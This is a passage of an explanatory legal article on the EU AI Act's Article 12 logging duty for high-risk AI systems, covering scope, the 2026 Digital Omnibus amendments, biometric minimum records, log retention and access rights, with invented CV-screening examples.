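# Article 12 of the EU AI Act: automatic logging for high-risk AI systems

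## The AI Act, high-risk systems and when the logging duty applies

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices outright, leaves most systems alone, and places the most requirements on systems that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. An event is any change in or around such a system that software can record, such as an output, an error or a person overriding a result. The log is the system's automatically generated record of events, made up of separate entries.

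Suppose a hospital uses a program that ranks job applications. An entry in its log might look like this (the example is invented, and Article 12 prescribes no format):

| Time | Component | Event type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2028, 09:42:07 UTC | Ranking model, version 3.2 | Output | Application 48213 scored 0.41; interview threshold 0.50 |

If a recruiter moves the applicant to the interview list anyway, the system could add a second entry, labelled "human override". An investigator could then tell from the two entries that the program rejected the applicant and a person reversed the decision. Neither entry explains why the score was 0.41. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, gives hiring as one example of where it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when nobody can find out why an AI system reached its decision. The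 stated purpose of the logs is "traceability", which Article 12 does not define, and how far logs can solve this problem is disputed.

### Which systems are high-risk, and who is responsible

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under EU product laws or because of its intended use. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, if those laws require a third party to assess the product. The Commission's overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Article 6(2) covers systems intended for certain uses in the eight areas named in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.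 Examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or scores applicants for credit.

Both routes exclude some systems, and Article 12 does not apply to those. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and narrowed the product route. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Features that serve only convenience or efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would endanger people. Under the Annex III route, a provider may conclude under Article 6(3) that its system poses no significant risk of harm even though it operates in a listed area. The provider must document that assessment and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

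The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that wrote the program for itself would be both. The provider is responsible for meeting Article 12 because the article concerns what the system is able to do, but both the provider and the deployer have duties to keep the logs.

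Under Article 25, a company that turns another firm's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and must then make logging work in software it may not have written. The Omnibus sets out what the original provider must give the new one, including technical documentation and targeted technical access. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

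Articles 8 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 8 contains the general duty to comply, and the others cover, in order, risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets these requirements. Most of the evidence at that stage comes from design work and testing. Logs add evidence from real use, which the provider needs for post-market monitoring, where it collects and analyses data on the system's performance.

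### What a harmonised standard does

Harmonised standards are meant to reduce the risk that a provider builds a logging function in good faith and a regulator later finds it inadequate under Article 12. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. Once the Commission has cited the finished standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means an authority must assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless the authority can show otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that logs in some other way must itself show that its logging satisfies Article 12.

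Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), as amended by the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place, covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It would lose the option if the standards or specifications it applied covered everything except logging.

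The harmonised standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers providers' quality management systems, came out in October 2026. The others, including two drafts relevant to logging, were still in development.

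### How the wording of Article 12 changed

The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. Article 12 of the proposal required providers to design high-risk systems that could record events automatically while operating, and this capability had to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. Under a separate paragraph, the logs had to help people notice situations in which the system might present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and to support post-market monitoring. FEDMA, a marketing trade association, reproduces that paragraph in its comparison, *AI Act Changes following EP political compromise 2 May 2023* (2023).

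The Council, which represents the member states' governments, unanimously adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU, *Preparation for the trilogue*, 2023). Its version reduced the duty to a technical one, under which a system must "technically allow for" automatic recording. It also removed the sentence about recognised standards, turned the purposes into a list, and added to that list the monitoring that deployers carry out while they use the system.

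The text Parliament voted on in its 14 June 2023 session added the logging of energy use. A new paragraph 2a, which FEDMA reproduces from the previous month's political compromise, required logging capabilities that would record energy consumption and allow resource use and environmental impact to be measured or calculated in every phase of the system's lifecycle. This would have changed the character of the article, since a log of electricity use is of little help in reconstructing a decision about a person. *The European Parliaments amendments to the AI Act*, from the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, judged the energy provisions feasible and said that the methods for them either existed or were in sight. The institute objected to their scope, because high-risk status under the Act is not necessarily connected with environmental damage. It wanted the rules to cover ecologically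 sensitive uses too, such as AI that controls large industrial installations.

The negotiators dropped paragraph 2a. Algolia's *Article 12*, a copy of the compromise before the final renumbering, does not mention energy logging. It marks the Commission's old monitoring paragraph as deleted because its content had moved into the Council's list. The final text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, is close to the Council's in structure and wording. The short list of minimum records for remote biometric identification stayed in the text throughout the process.

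Between 2021 and 2024, the Act therefore lost both Parliament's energy records and the Commission's express requirement that logging follow recognised standards. Providers still have a strong reason to follow a harmonised standard, because doing so gives them a presumption of conformity. However, a provider that uses a different but adequate method is not in breach.

### The dates, and the reason for the delay

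Under the original Act, Article 12 would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The Omnibus delayed the Annex III date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I date by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

In recital 40, the legislature attributed the postponement to delays in standards, common specifications and other guidance, and in establishing national authorities. It reasoned that keeping the original timetable would have jeopardised the effective application of the rules and significantly raised the cost of implementing them. CEN and CENELEC did miss their deadlines for the standards. The new dates in the amended Article 113 are fixed and do not depend on a standard being ready. In recital 40, the legislature only urges the Commission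 to have supporting measures in place in time. If the logging standards are delayed again, providers will have to comply with Article 12 on the basis of its text alone.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 12, or of Articles 19 and 26, which govern how long providers and deployers keep the logs. Its list of amendments goes directly from Article 11 to Article 17, then to Articles 25 and 27.

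### Systems that escape the duty or may wait

The largest group is likely to be systems already on the market. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the Omnibus applies this test to the type and model rather than to each unit. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the date may therefore keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. For example, a company that first sells a CV-ranking program in November 2027 could still be selling that design in 2035 without any logging, as far as the AI Act is concerned.

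Much will depend on what counts as a significant change, especially for providers that update their software every few weeks. Recital 177 of the original Act says the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change made after market entry that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider intends the system. This definition is hard to apply to older systems, because a program that went on sale before the rules applied may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act against which to compare the change.

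Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design has changed. A public agency's benefits-scoring system will therefore need logs by then even if it is never altered, whereas a private bank's unaltered credit-scoring system may not.

A new Article 2(13) may give makers of regulated products another kind of relief. It directs the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. These acts may limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to systems that are high-risk by the product route, if the relevant product law already gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Medical device law is one of the laws that could qualify. The acts could limit Article 12 and the provider's retention duty in Article 19, but not the deployer's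 duties in Article 26. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to such an act, which can be extended by another three, so manufacturers may not know the outcome until early 2028.

Article 12 no longer applies directly to machinery. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, from Section A of Annex I to Section B, and only a few other articles of the AI Act apply to products under Section B. Logging rules for machines are to come through machinery law instead. The Commission must amend the Machinery Regulation's health and safety requirements to reflect Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act, and the amendments must apply by 2 August 2028. Those articles do not include Article 26, so the Commission is not required to carry over the duty of a business using a machine to keep the machine's logs. Until machinery has its own AI standards,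 a manufacturer can gain a presumption of conformity by relying on the harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

### The missing guidelines

Article 96 requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, which could help providers while they wait for standards. The before-and-after text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* shows that the Omnibus added Article 26, so the guidelines must now also cover how deployers should handle logs. The amended provision sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on the overlap with product law, but no deadline for the guidelines on these articles.

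There is no sign that the Commission had issued guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 or 26 by late November 2026. In January, Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, announced that guidance on the various high-risk requirements was planned for 2026. In May, the Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which help a provider decide whether its system is high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. In November, it consulted on another draft, described in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The template is only for Article 27, which requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a fortnightly digest, listed the template among the developments of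 the preceding weeks, but no guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 or 26.

The Commission must publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Article 12 requires logs partly to support that monitoring, so the guidance may give providers some idea of which events to record. It could arrive as little as three months before the rules begin to apply to Annex III systems.

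## What a high-risk system must be able to record

Until the Commission issues its guidelines, a provider has to work mainly from the short text of Article 12. The first paragraph contains the general duty, the second lists three purposes the logs must serve, and the third sets minimum records for remote biometric identification. Two non-binding documents help with interpretation. One is a guide to logs by AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI. According to AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Commission working group will use the Spanish guides as a basis for the European ones. The other is CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), a draft standard on logging sent out for comment in May 2026.

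### A capability, or a duty to log?

Under Article 12(1), a high-risk system must "technically allow for" automatic recording. Read literally, this requires only the capability to record, so a system sold with logging switched off could comply as long as the buyer can switch it on. AESIA also reads the article as a duty to build in the technical means, and CEN's draft requires providers to design and implement the system with "the technical capability" to record events. The wording is a little stronger for biometric systems, whose logging capabilities must "provide" the minimum records.

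Other articles determine whether anyone has to use the capability. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to describe, "where relevant", the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 26(1), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow those instructions. It also refers to paragraph 6, the duty to keep logs. If the instructions for the hospital's CV-ranking program require logging to stay on, the hospital breaches Article 26 by switching it off.

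This argument fails if the instructions don't require the deployer to use logging. Article 13(3)(f) only requires the provider to describe the logging mechanism. Article 26(6) covers logs the system has generated, so it does not clearly apply to a system that has generated none. A provider could present logging as optional, and a hospital that never activated it would have followed the instructions.

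The hospital and the provider would still have difficulties elsewhere in the Act, because the hospital must monitor how the system operates and the provider must collect data on its performance in use. Under Article 12(2), logging is also meant "to ensure" traceability, which an unused function cannot do. The better view is that Article 12 alone requires only the capability to log, but the Act as a whole is written on the assumption that the logs will exist. A careful provider will turn logging on by default and tell deployers to leave it on.

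### "Automatic", "events" and "lifetime"

CEN's draft follows an international vocabulary standard in defining an "automatic" process as one that works without human intervention under specified conditions. A recruiter's own spreadsheet notes are therefore not part of the log, but the software can automatically record a person's actions, such as overriding a score.

The draft's definition of "event" includes an expected change that does not happen. If 500 CVs go into the ranking program and 499 scores come out, the missing score is an event. The draft's examples include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, processor use and security status. Almost anything software does would qualify, so the choice of which events to record has to be based on the purposes in Article 12(2).

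It is less clear when a system's "lifetime" begins. The final English text uses that word, but an English draft of November 2022 used "life cycle", as does the Spanish text that AESIA reproduces ("ciclo de vida"). *AI system logging*, an early proposal for a standard published by the British standards body BSI, pointed out that a life cycle might include the conformity assessment or might begin only after it. CEN's draft counts events from inception onwards, including those during product development and field tests.

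The three purposes suggest a narrower reading. Post-market monitoring and monitoring by deployers happen only once a system is in use, and a substantial modification is by definition made after market entry. The choice of reading makes little practical difference, because Annex IV already requires providers to include test logs in the technical documentation, as AESIA notes. The end of the period is clearer. A provider cannot design the logging to stop after a trial period while customers still use the system.

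### The three purposes

The first purpose of logging is to identify situations that may result in the system "presenting a risk" under Article 79(1) or in a substantial modification. Article 79(1) takes its concept of risk from EU product law and limits it to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the definition that CEN reproduces, the possible harm must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose or in normal or foreseeable use. A CV-ranking program that occasionally misranks an applicant may not meet this test, but one that consistently gives women lower scores probably would. A single log entry is rarely enough to tell the two cases apart, so the log has to allow comparisons across many decisions.

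AESIA advises providers to review each measure in their risk management system and decide whether they need to record an event as evidence. This is a practical way to start, but it covers only risks the provider has thought of. CEN's draft acknowledges that a provider may not have identified a risk before selling the system. Some general records, such as inputs, outputs and errors, are therefore worth having even if no known risk requires them.

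To spot a substantial modification, the provider or an authority must compare the system in use with the one that went through the conformity assessment. Version numbers and configuration changes are the obvious records for this. The instructions must list any changes the provider had planned at the time of the initial assessment, so a reader of the log can check an update against that list. The behaviour of a system that continues to learn after sale can change without a new version, so its log also needs some measure of performance.

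The second purpose, post-market monitoring, mainly serves the provider, which must be able to check whether the system continues to comply throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, Article 72(2) also requires the provider to analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

The third purpose is the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5). A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks systems on the market. It therefore needs some information quickly. In AESIA's example, a system that administers insulin logs the time and size of each dose, the patient's glucose level before and after, and alerts about dangerous patterns such as repeated doses within a short period. The clinic needs these alerts immediately, though the provider can study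 trends in the doses months later.

### How much traceability is "appropriate"?

Article 12(2) requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The Act does not define traceability, but CEN's draft does. Under the draft, the logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The hospital's log would therefore have to show that the ranking program ran as sold, but not why an applicant scored 0.41.

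The appropriate level of logging depends on the system's intended purpose. An insulin system may need to record every glucose reading, whereas a program that marks exams twice a year may have almost nothing to record between sessions. The provider has some influence over what it must log because it defines the intended purpose, but the definition includes its sales material as well as its instructions. A company that calls its product a CV-sorting tool in the manual but advertises it as a way to pick the best candidate must log for the advertised use too.

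Article 12 does not specify which fields a log entry must contain, how often the system must record a continuously changing value, or what format the log must take. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, likewise finds no specific guidance on which data to record, and advises providers to decide this based on the risk assessment and the intended purpose. AESIA lists fields that logs commonly contain, including a unique identifier, the time, the model version and its settings, the source of the input, the result, and links to related entries.

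Article 12 does not require logs to be protected against tampering. The cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties, but the party with the strongest motive to alter an entry may have authorised access, such as a hospital facing a discrimination claim. AESIA recommends access controls, storage on more than one server, and a record of who opened the logs, when and from where. These are sensible precautions, but a provider that omits them does not clearly breach Article 12.

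### An example: screening CVs

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted recruitment into five stages. The software extracts information from the CV and job description, converts it into vectors (lists of numbers that can be compared), scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. A person then makes the final decision. The table applies Article 12(2) to the hospital's program. The entries are invented, and the purposes are a reasonable reading of the article rather than an official classification.

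| Event | Possible entry | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction error | No work history found in application 48377 | Finding risks |
| Score | Application 48213 scored 0.41 by model version 3.2 | Post-market monitoring |
| Change of threshold | Interview threshold raised from 0.50 to 0.60 by user 17 | Deployer's monitoring |
| Model update | Version 3.2 replaced by version 3.3 | Finding substantial modifications |
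| Human override | Application 48213 moved to interview list by user 22 | Deployer's monitoring |
| Disparity alert | Women shortlisted at half the rate of men this month | Finding risks |

The provider could leave the successful conversion of a CV into a vector out of the log. The conversion is an event under CEN's broad definition, but a score cannot exist without it, so a separate entry would add no information. A failed conversion does need an entry, because otherwise the applicant might disappear from the process without anyone noticing.

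An investigator can use the record of the override only if they can connect it to the score it reversed, so both entries contain the application number. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log whose entries lack a clear meaning or links to one another may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail to support human oversight under Article 14. On this view, the legal basis for requiring such links is mainly Article 14, since Article 12 does not expressly mandate them.

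Two of the other events could be difficult to record. The provider may have built its program on another company's language model, and Punzi and colleagues describe how hard it can be for such providers to get the technical information they need. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the provider may not know there is an update to log. The disparity alert depends on knowing the applicants' sex, which a CV may not state.

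In AESIA's closest example, a system for promoting staff, the log includes similar alerts about discriminatory patterns, along with the candidates' profiles, the evaluators' comments and the justification for each decision. Recording all of this would make an investigation easier, but it would put a great deal of personal information in the log, and AESIA warns in the same guide against collecting unnecessary information. The hospital could keep the CVs in its recruitment database and log only the application numbers, provided it does not delete the CVs before the corresponding log entries.

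### The minimum for remote biometric identification

The Act sets a fixed list of records for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification. Recital 17 defines these as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. One example is a camera system that searches a station crowd for wanted people. Unlocking a phone with one's face isn't covered, because Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

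Under the November 2022 draft of the Act, which BSI quotes, these systems were to have specific requirements for logging and human oversight because technical inaccuracies could produce biased results, particularly in relation to age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. Clause 5.6 of CEN's draft has a subclause for each of the four records that Article 12(3) now requires.

| Record required by Article 12(3) | Subclause in prEN 18229-1 |
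|---|---|
| Start and end date and time of each use | 5.6.2 Period of operational use |
| Reference database searched | 5.6.3 Reference database |
| Input data that led to a match | 5.6.4 Input data |
| People who verified the result | 5.6.5 Natural persons involved in review |

The Act does not define a "use". CEN's draft defines "operational use" as a "continuous period during which the system is active and performing biometric identification". Under that definition, a station camera that runs without interruption for a month would have one use, with one start and one end. AESIA's example of a system that records staff attendance by face recognition instead logs the date and time of each identification. Whether such a system counts as remote depends on whether employees take an active part, for instance by stopping in front of the camera. A provider that follows AESIA's example might have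 thousands of log entries where the draft standard requires one.

The fourth record identifies the people who verify results under the human oversight rule in Article 14(5). Under that rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 of the Act allows one of them to be the system's operator, and suggests that having the system automatically log their separate verifications could be enough. Article 12(3) does not mention their conclusions, but a log that only named the two people would be of little use if they had disagreed.

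The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. If a single officer checks an alert in such a case, it is unclear whether the log must name that officer, because the fourth record refers to verification under Article 14(5). CEN's heading uses the broader word "review", which would fit a check by one person.

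Police forces also have an older logging duty under Article 25 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, which governs data protection in policing and criminal justice. They must log the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data in automated systems. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it. A force that uses facial recognition needs both sets of records, because Article 12(3) does not require the justification for a search and the directive does not require the image that produced a match or the names of those who verified it.

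For searches of recorded material, known as post-remote identification, Article 26(10) also requires police to document each use in the relevant police file. Deployers must also submit annual reports on their use of these systems. If police need authorisation for a search and are refused it, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. This appears to include any matched images in the log, so the deletion may remove some of the evidence of an unauthorised search.

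### What the biometric minimum cannot reveal

Suppose a camera system scans 10,000 people in a station, five of whom are on a watchlist. It raises 12 alerts, three correct and nine wrong, and misses the other two watchlisted people. The minimum log contains the 12 images that led to a match. An investigator who compares them with the watchlist can discover that nine of the 12 alerts, or 75%, were wrong.

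The log does not record the two people the system missed, so nobody could learn from it that the system failed to find 40% of the people it was looking for. Under CEN's definition of a use, the log does not contain the number of people scanned either. Nine false alerts among the 9,995 people who were not on the list is a rate of about 0.09%. If the system had scanned only 1,000 people, the rate would have been about ten times higher, but the log could have looked the same. The missing count also makes bias difficult to detect. If six of the nine false alerts concern women, an investigator would need to know how many women passed the camera before concluding that the system works less well for them.

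Privacy is a good reason not to keep everything. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and limits how long an organisation may keep it in identifiable form. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) applies both principles to AI records and recommends deletion policies that retain only what is necessary. A complete log of the station would contain images of 9,988 people who triggered no alert. Anyone with access could later search those images for a different person and find out when that person had passed through.

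This reason does not apply to a count. The system could add one to a running total for each face it scans, without storing the face. That total would be enough to calculate the overall rate of false alerts. Measuring how often the system misses people on the watchlist requires a separate test, for example with volunteers whose photographs the operator adds to the watchlist before they walk past the camera. The four records are a minimum, and the general duty in Article 12(2) also applies to biometric systems. Since a provider needs the number of people scanned to monitor how often its system raises false alerts, there is a strong case that Article 12(2) already requires the system to be able to record that number.

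## Who keeps the logs, for how long, and who can demand them

Articles 19 and 26(6) set almost the same log retention rules for providers and deployers. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), each must keep the logs "under their control" for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

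| Record | Who keeps it | How long | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs under the provider's control | Provider (Article 19) | At least six months | Not stated |
| Logs under the deployer's control | Deployer (Article 26(6)) | At least six months | Not stated |
| Technical documentation | Provider (Article 18) | Ten years | When the system goes on the market or into service |
| Logs of banks and other regulated financial institutions | The institution, as provider or deployer | As financial services law requires | As financial services law requires |

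The natural reading is that the hospital must keep each log entry for six months after the system records it. On 1 October 2028, it would therefore need to hold every entry recorded since 1 April.

Some purposes call for a longer period. Six months would hardly be appropriate for a program that marks a school's exams every January, because nobody could then compare one January's marking with the next to check whether the program had become stricter. No authority fixes the period in advance, so providers and deployers each choose one and may have to defend it later.

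Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the technical documentation must be kept twenty times as long as the logs. This ratio compares a fixed ten years for the documentation with a minimum of six months for the logs, and the two periods start at different times. If a program is first sold in January 2028, its provider may discard the documentation in January 2038 but must keep a log entry from December 2037 until June 2038. For most of the program's life, though, the provider may discard log entries long before the documentation. An investigator who arrives after two years can learn how the program was designed to work, but perhaps not what it did with a particular application. Test logs are an exception because they are part of the technical documentation and must be kept as long.

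Financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance keep their logs as part of the records those rules already require. A bank that scores loan applicants therefore has to check financial services law to find out how long to keep its logs. Mahale objects that the level of detail required in those records was set without this kind of log in mind.

### What "under their control" means

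The Act does not define control. Suppose the software company hosts the CV-ranking program and the hospital's recruiters use it through a browser. The log entries are on the company's servers, so the company must keep them. Article 26(6) probably applies to the hospital too if the contract lets it download the log or choose the deletion date, since either gives it some control, but it probably has no logs to keep if it can only view a dashboard.

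If the hospital runs the program on its own machines, the hospital must keep the log, and the company has no duty to keep entries it never receives. The company still needs performance data for post-market monitoring, so it will usually want the hospital to send it some entries. Because it controls those copies, it must keep them.

If the company hosts the logs, the hospital may lose access to records of its own decisions when the contract ends, and the company may delete them six months later. If the hospital holds the only copy, an applicant who accuses it of discrimination has to get that evidence from the hospital itself.

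A further gap arises if the company built its program on another firm's language model, because some events may appear only in that firm's records. That firm is neither the provider nor the deployer of the CV-ranking program, so neither retention duty applies to it. Mahale notes that no single party in such a chain necessarily holds the whole record. Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This requirement does not cover suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Where it applies, a careful provider would use the agreement to obtain the supplier's logs.

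Another weakness is that Article 19 has no rule for keeping logs available if a provider goes out of business, whereas Article 18(2) requires member states to arrange this for technical documentation.

### The pull of data protection law

A log entry about application 48213 is personal data even if it contains only that number, because the hospital can link the number to a person. The GDPR therefore applies alongside the AI Act, whose retention articles expressly allow data protection law to override the six-month minimum.

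The GDPR will rarely prevent an organisation from keeping logs for the six-month minimum. It limits storage according to purpose rather than setting a fixed period, and a legal duty to keep a record for six months is normally reason enough. Conflicts arise mostly over how much personal detail to log and over keeping logs longer than the minimum. A hospital that wants to keep every entry from its hiring system for five years in case someone sues must explain why it needs five. It could instead keep individual entries for one year and then only monthly totals, such as the share of women shortlisted. The totals would still show trends, but nobody could use them to reconstruct individual decisions.

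Applicants can also use the GDPR to see what the log contains about them. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a bank customer could find out when and why staff had consulted his data, but not usually which employees did. By the same reasoning, the hospital may have to tell an applicant that a recruiter overrode her score, but not which recruiter it was.

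The recruiter also has an interest in the log. A year of entries for "user 22" would show how often that person overrides the program's scores, how quickly they work and when they take breaks. If managers used the log to assess performance, recruiters might stop overriding scores, which would weaken human oversight. The hospital can reduce this risk by logging a code instead of a name, storing the key separately and barring the use of the log in performance reviews. Article 2(11) of the AI Act also allows member states to protect workers more strictly.

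Official advice on these conflicts is still to come. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, is preparing joint guidelines with the Commission. The EDPB said in an October 2025 notice, *109th Plenary meeting*, that work had begun. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, said they expected the guidelines to be published that year. In March, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that a draft would go out for consultation within months.

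By early December 2026 there was no sign of a published draft, and it is unclear how much the text will help with logs. *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) relays an EDPB official's list of topics: transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. Retention periods are not on the list, though they could come under accountability. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), however, includes traceability and data subjects' rights among the points where the two laws meet.

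### A complaint after seven months

In a hypothetical case, a private hospital in France uses a CV-ranking program that first went on sale in January 2028, so the logging rules apply in full. The program fails to read one applicant's work history.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2028 | The program logs "no work history found" for application 48377 and scores it 0.22; the threshold is 0.50 |
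| 17 March 2028 | The hospital rejects the applicant |
| 14 September 2028 | The six-month minimum for the entries of 14 March ends |
| 15 September 2028 | The hospital's software deletes those entries automatically |
| 16 October 2028 | The applicant complains of discrimination |

The hospital has met the six-month minimum, but it is harder to say whether six months was "appropriate". Article L1134-5 of the French Labour Code allows five years for a discrimination claim, from when the discrimination comes to light. In Germany, Section 15(4) of the General Equal Treatment Act normally requires a rejected applicant to claim in writing within two months. Six months would cover most German cases but few French ones. In France, the hospital could move older entries to an archive that only its lawyers can open, which is easier to defend under the GDPR than leaving them in the live log for years.

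The applicant's prospects now depend on where the program ran. If the company hosted it and keeps entries for a year to monitor performance, the entry recording the extraction error is still on its servers. If the program ran on the hospital's machines, the entry is probably gone. The company might still rerun the CV through version 3.2, if the hospital has kept the CV and the company has kept the old version.

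An earlier letter from the applicant would have changed this, but few rejected applicants will know their rights in time to send one. Article 26(11) requires the hospital to tell applicants that it is using the system, so she could have asked for her data in April. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, she could also have required the hospital to keep data that it no longer needed but that she needed for a legal claim.

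### Who can demand the logs

| Who asks | Whom they ask | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent authority | Provider, or its EU representative if it is based outside the EU | Articles 21(2) and 22(3) | Reasoned request; logs under the provider's control |
| Market surveillance authority | Deployer | Article 74(1) with Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 | Information relevant to compliance |
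| AI Office | Providers it supervises | Article 75a | Reaches a deployer only if it is the provider or in the same group |
| Equality body or other rights body | Market surveillance authority | Article 77 | Information necessary for its mandate |
| Data protection authority | Whoever holds the personal data | Article 58 GDPR | Data protection matters |
| Affected person | Whoever decides how and why to use the data, here the hospital | Article 15 GDPR | Data about that person |

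Article 26 has no counterpart to Article 21(2), so the Act gives authorities no express right to a deployer's logs. Authorities can still obtain those logs, because Article 74(1) extends to deployers the general powers of EU product law, including the power to require documents and data.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole responsibility for two main kinds of system, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The first is systems whose provider, or another firm in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions including regulated products and critical infrastructure. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office would therefore supervise the company behind the hospital's program if that company also built the program's language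 model, while a national authority would supervise it if it had bought the model from someone else.

Under Article 75a(6), the AI Office can order an operator to retain all data the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. This is the Act's clearest means of keeping a log from being deleted when its retention period ends, but an order cannot recover entries already deleted and does not apply to an independent deployer such as the hospital. National authorities do not have this power under the Act, because Article 75a(6) gives it to the AI Office in addition to the powers they share.

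The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if it continues, from its end. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a ten-year limit. An investigation could continue long after the minimum retention period for the logs ends, and the logs could be deleted before then unless the AI Office orders their retention early.

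The Omnibus also changed how bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation. Previously, they could request it directly from whoever held it. Under the amended Article 77, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary and "without undue delay". In the example, the hospital's deletion schedule continues to run during this extra step. However, the new text covers "information" as well as documentation, which makes it easier to argue that logs are included, and the power is no longer limited to Annex III systems.

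Article 12 gives affected people no right to see the logs. They can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the logs would go to the authority rather than to them.

### Does the right to an explanation already apply?

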